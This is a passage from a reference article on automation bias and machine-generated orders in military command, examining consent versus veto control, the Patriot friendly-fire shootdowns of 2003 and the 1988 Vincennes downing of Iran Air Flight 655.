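# Operator authority and automation bias when AI issues commands in military chains

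## How a machine's output becomes an order

Command and control is the military's term for how commanders direct forces, including the people, procedures and software involved. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, adopt the US Defense Department's definition, in which a designated commander exercises authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. For most of military history, that direction passed from one person to another. Today a computer often supplies part of its content, such as which aircraft is hostile or which unit should fire at it. A machine-generated order is an instruction whose content a computer produced, whether a person or the system itself passes it on.

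Such orders are older than the current interest in AI. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces them through US air defence. At first, gun crews fired at whatever threatened them and hardly coordinated with their neighbours. With the arrival of long-range bombers, and of missiles too expensive to fire freely, somebody had to choose the best-placed unit to fire one or two missiles at each intruder while avoiding friendly fighters. By the 1970s the Army had computers for this. One, the Missile Minder, recommended which unit should take which target, and its operators could let it generate the commands for an air battle automatically. Patriot, the missile system the Army fielded in the early 1980s, moved some of that logic into the weapon.

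### From radar echo to launch

When an aircraft flies towards a defended area, the radar picks up an echo, and software joins successive echoes into a track, the system's running record of one object with its position, speed and assigned identity. The software may already hide some tracks at this stage, and operators cannot question the removal of a track they never saw. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, has a setting that removes from the display any track that fits preset criteria for a false one, such as weather clutter.

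The next step is classification, in which an operator or a computer labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how Aegis and Patriot do this. Both systems use much the same evidence: the object's location, its speed, the electronic signals it emits, and whether it answers an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply with a code). The operator weighs this evidence and assigns the label in manual identification, and the computer does so in automatic identification, although Aegis crews can still work through the identification by hand while the automatic mode runs.

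The clues are less reliable than they seem. A missing IFF reply may mean an enemy or a broken transponder, and a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that the IFF equipment may be at fault. The manual advises getting as many units as possible onto the contact. If time is short and no correct reply comes, it requires the crew to assume the contact is an enemy, so a shortage of time can determine the classification.

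Once the track is identified, the computer ranks the threats and presents the dangerous ones. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and under a matching Aegis setting, a person has to order the engagement. In the automatic modes, the system fires at any target that meets set parameters, and a person can only halt it. The fire order goes to the launcher, which launches the missile, and the system guides it to the target.

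A person can therefore correct the label, decline to engage, or halt an engagement that has begun. People can also intervene earlier, when they set the areas, speeds and other parameters that the automatic modes use. This stage is easy to forget because it comes before any aircraft appears, but an error made then will later reach the operator's screen as a symbol that looks reliable.

### Consent, veto and the levels in between

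That engagement includes most of the roles a machine can play in a chain of command. The roles differ in what the computer produces and, at least as much, in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Role of the machine | What it produces | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An alert | Nothing further happens |
| Classification | A label, such as "hostile" | The label stands, and later steps use it |
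| Recommendation | A proposed target or course of action | Nothing further happens |
| Action under consent control | A prepared action that awaits approval | The action does not happen |
| Action under veto control | An action that will proceed by itself | The action goes ahead |
| Assignment of tasks | Instructions to people | The task stays undone, and someone may have to answer for it |

Under consent control, the system acts only if a person approves. Under veto control, it acts unless a person stops it in time, so a distracted operator can let a launch happen that consent control would have prevented. Military writers usually describe the human as "in the loop" under consent control and "on the loop" under veto control. The same hardware can be used with either. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, a radar-directed Gatling gun, can engage targets without human supervision,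 but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement.

Classification deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. A wrong label does damage by default, before the operator gives any consent.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan put these arrangements on a ten-level scale, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. Only one level separates consent control, at level 5, where the computer waits for the operator's approval, from veto control, at level 6, where it acts unless the operator objects within a time limit of a few seconds. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it informs the operator afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the operator.

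A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole weapon. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level. An air-defence system can then be near the top of the scale for analysis but at level 5 for firing, where it launches only if the operator consents. The operator bases that consent on the computer's analysis. The three researchers argued that designers should keep people actively involved even if that lowers theoretical performance, and should weigh the automation's reliability, the consequences if it fails, and its effects on the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skills.

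The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague's criticism that such scales may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels are therefore best read here as describing what the design permits. Kahn and colleagues cite one researcher's view that a semi-automatic system operated by badly trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

The person's remaining job is called human supervisory control. Sheridan defines it as one or more operators continually programming and receiving information from a computer that runs the process through its own sensors and effectors. The idea grew out of space flight, where radio delay kept ground controllers from steering a distant craft moment by moment, so the craft needed some control on board. A supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result.

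Hawley and colleagues argue that supervising an automated weapon is mostly no easier than operating it directly. Supervisors lose track of the situation because they no longer handle it themselves, and their manual skills decay. Even motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Supervisors must also know what correct behaviour looks like to notice that the system is behaving wrongly, but if anyone could specify that completely, a computer could do the checking faster. Human supervisors are therefore most useful in ambiguous cases, for which routine practice prepares them least.

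### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it. It causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, an operator fires at a friendly jet because the display shows a hostile missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject machine advice that is correct.

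Frequent agreement with a machine is not enough to show bias, because an operator who accepts nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right may be behaving sensibly. Bias is clearer when the operator follows the machine despite plainly visible evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues treat this as the severe form of the problem.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the vocabulary that much of this research still uses. Use is the operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and skewed decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation. They say false alarms commonly cause it, and that these multiply when designers ignore how rare the thing they want to detect is. In a made-up example, one of 1,000 tracks is hostile, and an alarm always detects hostile tracks but also goes off for 1 per cent of the others. It will sound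 about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. A crew that learns to ignore it will be right about ten times but will make one catastrophic mistake by ignoring the hostile track.

Their fourth term, abuse, concerns the people who design and buy the system rather than the operator. It covers automating functions without regard for human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks were not automated. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

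*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the research finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them. If a commander simply tells crews to trust the machine less, they will probably commit fewer errors of commission but also reject more good advice. A military needs crews to doubt the machine more when it is wrong, and general suspicion does not produce that.

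### Software that assigns tasks to people

So far, humans have been in command of the machines, at least formally. Paul Scharre, a US defence analyst, calls this centaur warfighting, after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect the reverse in much of future war. They use the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, to describe a team of people under the control, supervision or command of an AI.

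Machines have advanced further at planning, prioritising and combining data than at moving through mud or handling awkward objects, so it is easier to replace a team's leader than the people who do its physical work. This has already happened in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, goods have no fixed shelf. An algorithm stores them wherever retrieval will be quickest, and workers could not find them without the device that directs them. An artillery crew that hauls and loads shells for targets a computer picked would be in a similar position.

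Software in a soldier's headset may only give advice, but if it is usually right and draws on drones and satellites that the soldier cannot see, overruling it starts to look reckless towards everyone nearby. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the advice eventually acquires "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". If minotaur teams react faster and win, competition will give even armies that dislike the idea a strong reason to adopt it.

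Scharre replied in the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a recorded debate with Sparrow. He thought the minotaur a fair warning, but stressed that people still choose whether and how to adopt a technology, as China and the United States have done differently with facial recognition. He said that armed forces were adopting AI slowly, with about 1 per cent of the US defence budget spent on it, and that officers resist giving up the use of force because it is so central to their profession. The budget figure is from 2023, and slow adoption may delay the minotaur but doesn't rule it out. His point about choice is stronger, though less so if an enemy adopts the technology first. Scharre also raised a difficulty for his own metaphor, which comes from chess. Teams of humans and computers were once the best players in the world, but by the time of the debate the human only got in the way.

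Simonetti and Tripodi give a different reason for doubt. They divide command into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and expect automation to speed up every phase except deciding, which will still need human judgement and experience. They may well be right about what good decisions require, but their forecast that humans will in effect make those decisions is less convincing, because the person responsible for deciding can approve whatever the machine produces.

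Sparrow and Henschke also raise moral objections to their own picture. Kant held that people must never be treated merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier that respect. In the republican tradition, freedom requires that nobody live under arbitrary power, and a machine cannot take part in the exchange of reasons that would make its power less arbitrary. A dead soldier's parents will also want to know whom to blame. Sparrow and Henschke find the first two objections hard to press, because human commanders also send people to die for larger purposes and soldiers accept this when they enlist. They expect the law to assign blame to some human further up the chain.

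They concede that the contrast is exaggerated. Real teams will mix both patterns, and the answer depends on where one draws the boundary, since an AI squad leader commands its squad but may itself answer to a human officer. This matters a good deal to the question of who runs the army, but little to the private at the bottom, who hears the same instruction in the headset either way.

### How an order differs from advice

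Recipients are expected to weigh advice, but an order is supposed to end their deliberation, partly through the rank of the person giving it. A subordinate normally assumes that the superior has seen more. Simonetti and Tripodi explain that this assumption is usually fair because an order comes after commanders have gathered and analysed information, assessed their resources and made a plan. The recipient sees the order but not the reasoning behind it. When an officer merely relays content that a computer produced, the message still carries the officer's rank, and the recipient may credit it with staff work that no human did.

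Armed forces generally punish soldiers who disobey a lawful order, but they ordinarily let soldiers judge whether to follow a recommendation. A machine has no rank, so its output is binding only if someone with authority makes it so. An officer can pass the output on as an order, or a standing instruction can require crews to engage whatever the system marks as hostile. Even without such an instruction, crews can come to treat the output as an order out of habit.

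Refusing a machine's order carries risks for the operator even where the law permits it. Sparrow remarked in the US Army War College debate that it will increasingly take "a brave human being" to override the machine. An operator who refuses a correct order may get comrades killed and will have to explain why they knew better than the computer, while one who follows a wrong order can at least point to the screen and the chain of command. Human-factors advice from 1980, which Hawley and colleagues repeat, held that decision aids should offer suggestions and never commands, because users accept a forgiving system more readily than an autocratic one. The imbalance in what operators risk is a better reason, and it also shows why phrasing orders as suggestions will not do much if everyone knows what happens to people who decline.

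### Four conditions for questioning

An operator who agrees with a machine's wrong output may not be biased if they had no other information to check it against. It therefore helps to ask about the operator's situation before their psychology. This reference uses its own working test, which does not come from doctrine or a published scale. An operator can question a machine-generated order in a way that could change the outcome only if they have time, evidence independent of the machine, the competence to judge that evidence, and effective authority to stop the action.

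An operator with ten seconds before launch has time to read a label but not to call the neighbouring unit and ask what it sees. A second display fed by the same faulty track will repeat the mistake, while a pilot's visual report might expose it. A crew member who has never identified a track by hand may look at an airliner's speed and course and see nothing that contradicts the word "hostile". A lieutenant without the authority to order a hold must wait for a distant headquarters to approve it, and the missile may launch before the approval arrives.

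People with time, evidence, skill and authority still make bad decisions, but a human check that lacks any one of the four is largely nominal. What is missing varies by job. A rifleman whom software sends to clear a building may have several minutes, his own eyes and years of training, but no right to refuse. The operator of an air-defence system in automatic mode has the authority to halt an engagement but may lack the time, evidence and skill to judge whether to do so.

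## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In both cases, the Patriot's screen had shown the aircraft as a missile. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his jet. The Army had sent the Patriots to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reported that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all.

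### What Patriot leaves to its crew

Two soldiers control a Patriot battery's engagements from a station on a truck. Software compares each track's flight path and other features, including a missing IFF reply, with stored criteria and displays a symbol such as friend, unknown or ballistic missile. The soldiers can select a symbol, query the object's IFF and open a page of further data, including its speed. In a busy battle, both look at the same display, and a manager at Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, told the Los Angeles Times that they confirm targets together. A battalion command centre above them combines the tracks of several batteries and can order those batteries to engage.

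Patriot's automatic mode leaves the crew only a veto, while its semi-automatic mode requires their consent to engage. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war, but Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its logic brittle, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and says automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement.

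The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and Hawley thinks the Patriot's success in the war made the Army complacent. That success was doubtful. The Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of the 47 Scud missiles it targeted, then cut the number to 24. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional study, told the Los Angeles Times that the best evidence supported four interceptions at most.

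### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its crew were following the published speeds and heights for the return. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their screen, coming straight at them. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer. The track now met all the classification criteria, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the British board of inquiry's findings.

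The Tornado matched the criteria because they were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF query was the Patriot crew's obvious check, and it failed for reasons they could not see. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. That finding is hard to assess, because the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled both modes on the Tornado.

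The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider view of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that an Iraqi missile had hit the battery the day before. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the board expected that the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is coming at its radar has a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but that training covered generic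 threats and neglected false alarms.

The crew could have held their fire. Headquarters could have stopped them only through the relay, and only if someone there had recognised the mistake in time. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

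### The F-16

The next day, an American F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked onto it. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An unnamed official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) that nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

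Here the person who had to question a machine was probably the pilot. Coyle assumed that the pilot knew a missile radar was tracking the jet but may have mistaken it for an Iraqi one, and Coyle thought firing was the right decision. The Defense Science Board likewise wrote that the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy system. A pilot could check by calling the airborne controllers, but had to survive until somebody answered. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on other pilots in the same position, who manoeuvred hard, dropped chaff to confuse the radar and called the controllers to make the battery break its lock.

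There is little public information about what the battery's screen showed. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The article gives no source, so this is weak evidence. If the account is true, the battery was under veto control with nobody there to veto, and only the pilot or an airborne controller could have prevented the exchange.

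### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back from the Karbala area to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery identified an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. Each report made the others look more credible, and the operators became "increasingly confident that they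 were all detecting the same hostile missile".

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes the second battery's screen using accounts from unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the unit earlier in the war but relied on these sources for the shootdown. They said the symbol looked like a highly credible ballistic missile and unlike any earlier false track. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The crew could have opened a page of speed data that would have distinguished a missile from an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it.

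By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, killing the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Post reported that the centre ordered a launch, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's wording, that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

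The sources also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley believes that interference between radars created a track where no missile existed, and that the interceptor, searching with its own seeker, found White's aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce a false missile trajectory from their pulses. If that happened here, the second battery's report added little evidence, because both batteries may have been picking up the same interference. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made the matter hard for investigators to settle.

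The command centre could have kept the launchers on standby. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not done so. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

About 100 miles to the south, another battery in the battalion saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, Riggs's sources said, but they had more time, examined the flight data and held fire.

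### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board's task force reported three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Second, air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Army's protocol for operating Patriot was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but there were only nine missile engagements in the 30 days of the war, amid some 41,000 coalition sorties.

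In those conditions, most alarms can be false even if the software rarely makes a mistake. Suppose that it detects all nine missiles and misreads one in every 1,000 friendly sorties as a missile. It would then raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones. For M missiles, S friendly sorties and a misreading rate of r, the share of alarms that are real is M ÷ (M + r × S).

| Missile attacks, all detected | Sorties misread | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
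|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 of 50, or 18% |
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 900 (invented, for comparison) | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 96% |

Four out of five alarms would therefore be wrong, even if the software identified 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties correctly. In the hypothetical heavy attack, crews would be right to trust the same software nearly as much as they had learned to.

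The nine missiles counted here are those that Patriot engaged. Crews let go six more that landed where they threatened nothing that needed defending, according to a Central Command spokeswoman quoted in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Counting all 15 as true alarms raises the first figure to 27 per cent and the second to 79. The calculation also assumes that each sortie had only one chance to be misread, but some 60 batteries were on watch, and the task force put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

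The misreading rates are assumptions, and the true rate is unknown. Riggs described hundreds of false missile tracks, many of which matched no aircraft. If there were two hundred, real missiles would have made up about 4 per cent of alarms. Yet US crews fired in only 11 engagements, two of them at allied aircraft, so they must have dismissed many of the false tracks or been unable to fire at them.

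An 18 per cent chance of an incoming missile, perhaps with a chemical warhead, is still too high to ignore. But the symbol alone is poor grounds for firing, so it is well worth taking a few seconds to check the speed data.

### Undisciplined automation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's organisation how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley describes the team's answer, which had two themes, in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

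The team called the first "undisciplined automation", which is much the same failing that Parasuraman and Riley called "abuse". Designers automated every function they could, and users adopted the result. This left Patriot's operators to watch the engagement process and override it when its logic was wrong.

The second theme was misuse, in the form of automation bias among the crews. The team avoided blaming the crews too much, because they had done what the Army trained them to do and its command climate encouraged. Patriot units were expected to trust the system without question. After 1991 the Army had also reduced crew training and assigned less experienced people. Its own board of inquiry criticised rote drills that left little room for critical thinking, and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Hawley had warned of much of this in a 1992 working paper, which he and his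 colleagues published in 2005 as *The Human Side of Automation*. A warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

The evidence for automation bias is stronger for the institution than for the crews who fired. The crew that shot down the Tornado made an IFF query, and the result supported what the screen showed. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 did not read the speed data, but they had only seconds, and a second battery seemed to agree with them. Neither crew ignored plain evidence that the machine was wrong. Their commanders had years of test results and much more time to consider them.

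Some crews were already sceptical of the system before the invasion. In Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers focus on a missile symbol until a Raytheon employee burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. Soldiers said they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. Their commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon, whose trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, and an internal Army report concluded that sharing that battery's experience could have minimised the problem.

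### Did the fault lie in how the Army bought Patriot?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that inquiries like these begin too late in a system's history. Militaries usually buy software in a fixed sequence called the waterfall model. They specify requirements, then design, build, test and field the system. Soldiers try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. According to Ding, this leads to confusing interfaces, leaves hazards undiscovered, and makes known hazards hard to remove. He traces Patriot's troubles to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise its software.

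Much of the record supports Ding. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in training. The launcher order that killed White also looks like a failure of design. An interface on which "ready" can mean "fire", depending on a setting chosen earlier, makes that mistake easy, and trials with working crews might well have exposed the problem. Hawley, on whom Ding draws heavily, regards the acquisition process as the more daunting obstacle.

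The theory explains other facts less well. On the night the Tornado was lost, the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, and the known IFF fault was in the British aircraft. The missing communications equipment, the unloaded codes and the planned route past Patriot batteries were failures of deployment and coordination. The false tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown also fit Ding's theory poorly. Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to discover them, and the Army had discovered them in Jordan and Kuwait by the time of the invasion but did not circulate a warning.

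Even the known faults may have had more to do with priorities than with the order of development. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Coyle said that joint tests had revealed problems in telling friend from foe in the early 1990s, and that fixing them "clearly was not a priority". The Pentagon had the time and money to act on the test results, but the $3 billion it spent on Patriot between the two wars went mainly to making the system better at tracking and destroying ballistic missiles.

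Ding also doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because they would have had so little time and information. That is plausible for the Tornado, but the officers to the south had the same equipment, looked at the flight data and held fire. The day after White's death, the crew of the battery that had killed him saw fifteen ballistic missiles on their screen at once and had lost contact with the command centre. Riggs's sources said the crew had authority to shoot, but the officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The software had not changed overnight, but White's death had changed the crew's expectations, which suggests that those expectations mattered a great deal.

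The way Patriot was acquired therefore best explains why it made such errors and why they were hard to catch. The Army's decision to rely on automatic engagement, when batteries were isolated and many friendly aircraft were overhead, better explains why those errors killed people. Better development might have prevented the system's flaws, but commanders could have corrected the way they planned to use it before the war, with the equipment they had.

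### What changed afterwards

The first change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to someone with a wider view of the sky, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to request approval. Hawley thinks the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so it was never tested against a missile attack during the war. As of 2017, similar restrictions were still in force.

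The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as the standby order, but readying a launcher does not count as consent. In this reference's terms, the setting lets a crew return from veto control to consent control.

Training changed less. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with expert instructors, which trainees and the air-defence community received well. Units bought some of the equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method. By 2017 courses were not much longer, soldiers still left their posts before becoming proficient, and operational tests still produced incidents like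 those of the war, especially when events departed from the script.

Little is public about how crews use Patriot's modes in 2025 and 2026. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, but this is not evidence about Patriot crews unless investigators establish that a Patriot fired. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) did not name the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) leaned towards a Kuwaiti Patriot, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report that blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. In December, Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) still attributed the F-15E losses only to Kuwaiti air defences.

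### Which conditions for questioning held

| People who had to decide | Time | Evidence independent of the machine | Competence to judge it | Authority to stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado: battery crew | About a minute | Almost none, with a silent IFF and a weak link to headquarters | Partial: trained, but not to spot false alarms | Yes |
| F-16: pilot | Unknown, probably very short | Possibly, by calling airborne controllers | Unknown | Yes, over the pilot's own missile |
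| F/A-18: battery and command centre | Seconds | Speed data unread; the other battery's report may have shared the error | Doubtful: the officer misjudged what his order would do | Yes, but the order to prepare also fired |
| Second F/A-18: battery to the south | More than the battery that fired | Flight data, though from the same radars | Apparently sufficient | Yes in practice, despite orders to launch |

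Formal authority was the condition most often met, but it helped least on its own. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but had only doubt to weigh against the symbol on their display. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had deliberately added a human decision, yet the officer who made it did not realise he was making it.

The southern battery's check was not fully independent, because the flight data came from the same radars as the false label. It was still enough, because the data did not match the label and the officers were far enough from the front to have time to notice.

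## The Aegis shootdowns of 1988 and 2024

Crews using Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, have also shot down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's computers held correct data that should have made its officers hesitate. In 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter, partly because its crew relied on malfunctioning equipment.

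### Who decides in a ship's combat information centre

Aegis combines a powerful radar with computers that maintain tracks of detected objects and control the ship's missiles. Its operators sit in the combat information centre, a room of consoles and large displays, and talk over shared headset channels. One identifies tracks, another maintains the overall track picture and a third prepares the missiles. Officers above them advise the captain based on what they hear.

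On *Vincennes*, only Captain Will Rogers and the tactical action officer, who helped him direct combat, had authority to release weapons. Rogers did not usually read raw data because his operators had more training at it. He had also rearranged the team for the Persian Gulf, seating his best air-defence officer beside him as an adviser and giving a less experienced officer the post that normally coordinated the ship's air defence. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, thought this had removed a second check on the operators' reports.

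### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser *Vincennes*. *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* went after them, and *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the fight. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, reconstructed the next few minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

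Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late, four minutes after the guns opened fire. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The times below are local and the distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Airliner's distance and altitude, from the tapes | Aboard *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 ft | The radar detects the aircraft |
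| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The adviser tells the regional commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 9,000 to 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, 11,000 ft | An operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
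| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The missiles hit |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, and the gunboats took up much of his attention during that time. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The turn sent books and loose equipment flying off the consoles.

The crew tried to check by sending five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, but heard nothing back. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. The warnings were also ambiguous, since each pilot had to work out from a course and speed whether he was the one in danger. The silence was therefore weak evidence of who was flying the aircraft, but Rogers counted it as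 a sign of hostility.

### How the airliner became an F-14

The misidentification of Flight 655 began with a standing instruction for US forces in the Gulf to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until somebody showed otherwise. The identification supervisor then saw a reply to an IFF query in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used, and he announced it over the headset channel.

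The airliner never sent that reply. The tapes show that it sent only a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Fogarty traced the mistake to the IFF indicator, which received replies from only one area until its operator moved that area by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator was still receiving replies from Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

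Another sailor then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display because of a reply that had come from somewhere else. The display did not distinguish radar measurements from the crew's conclusions.

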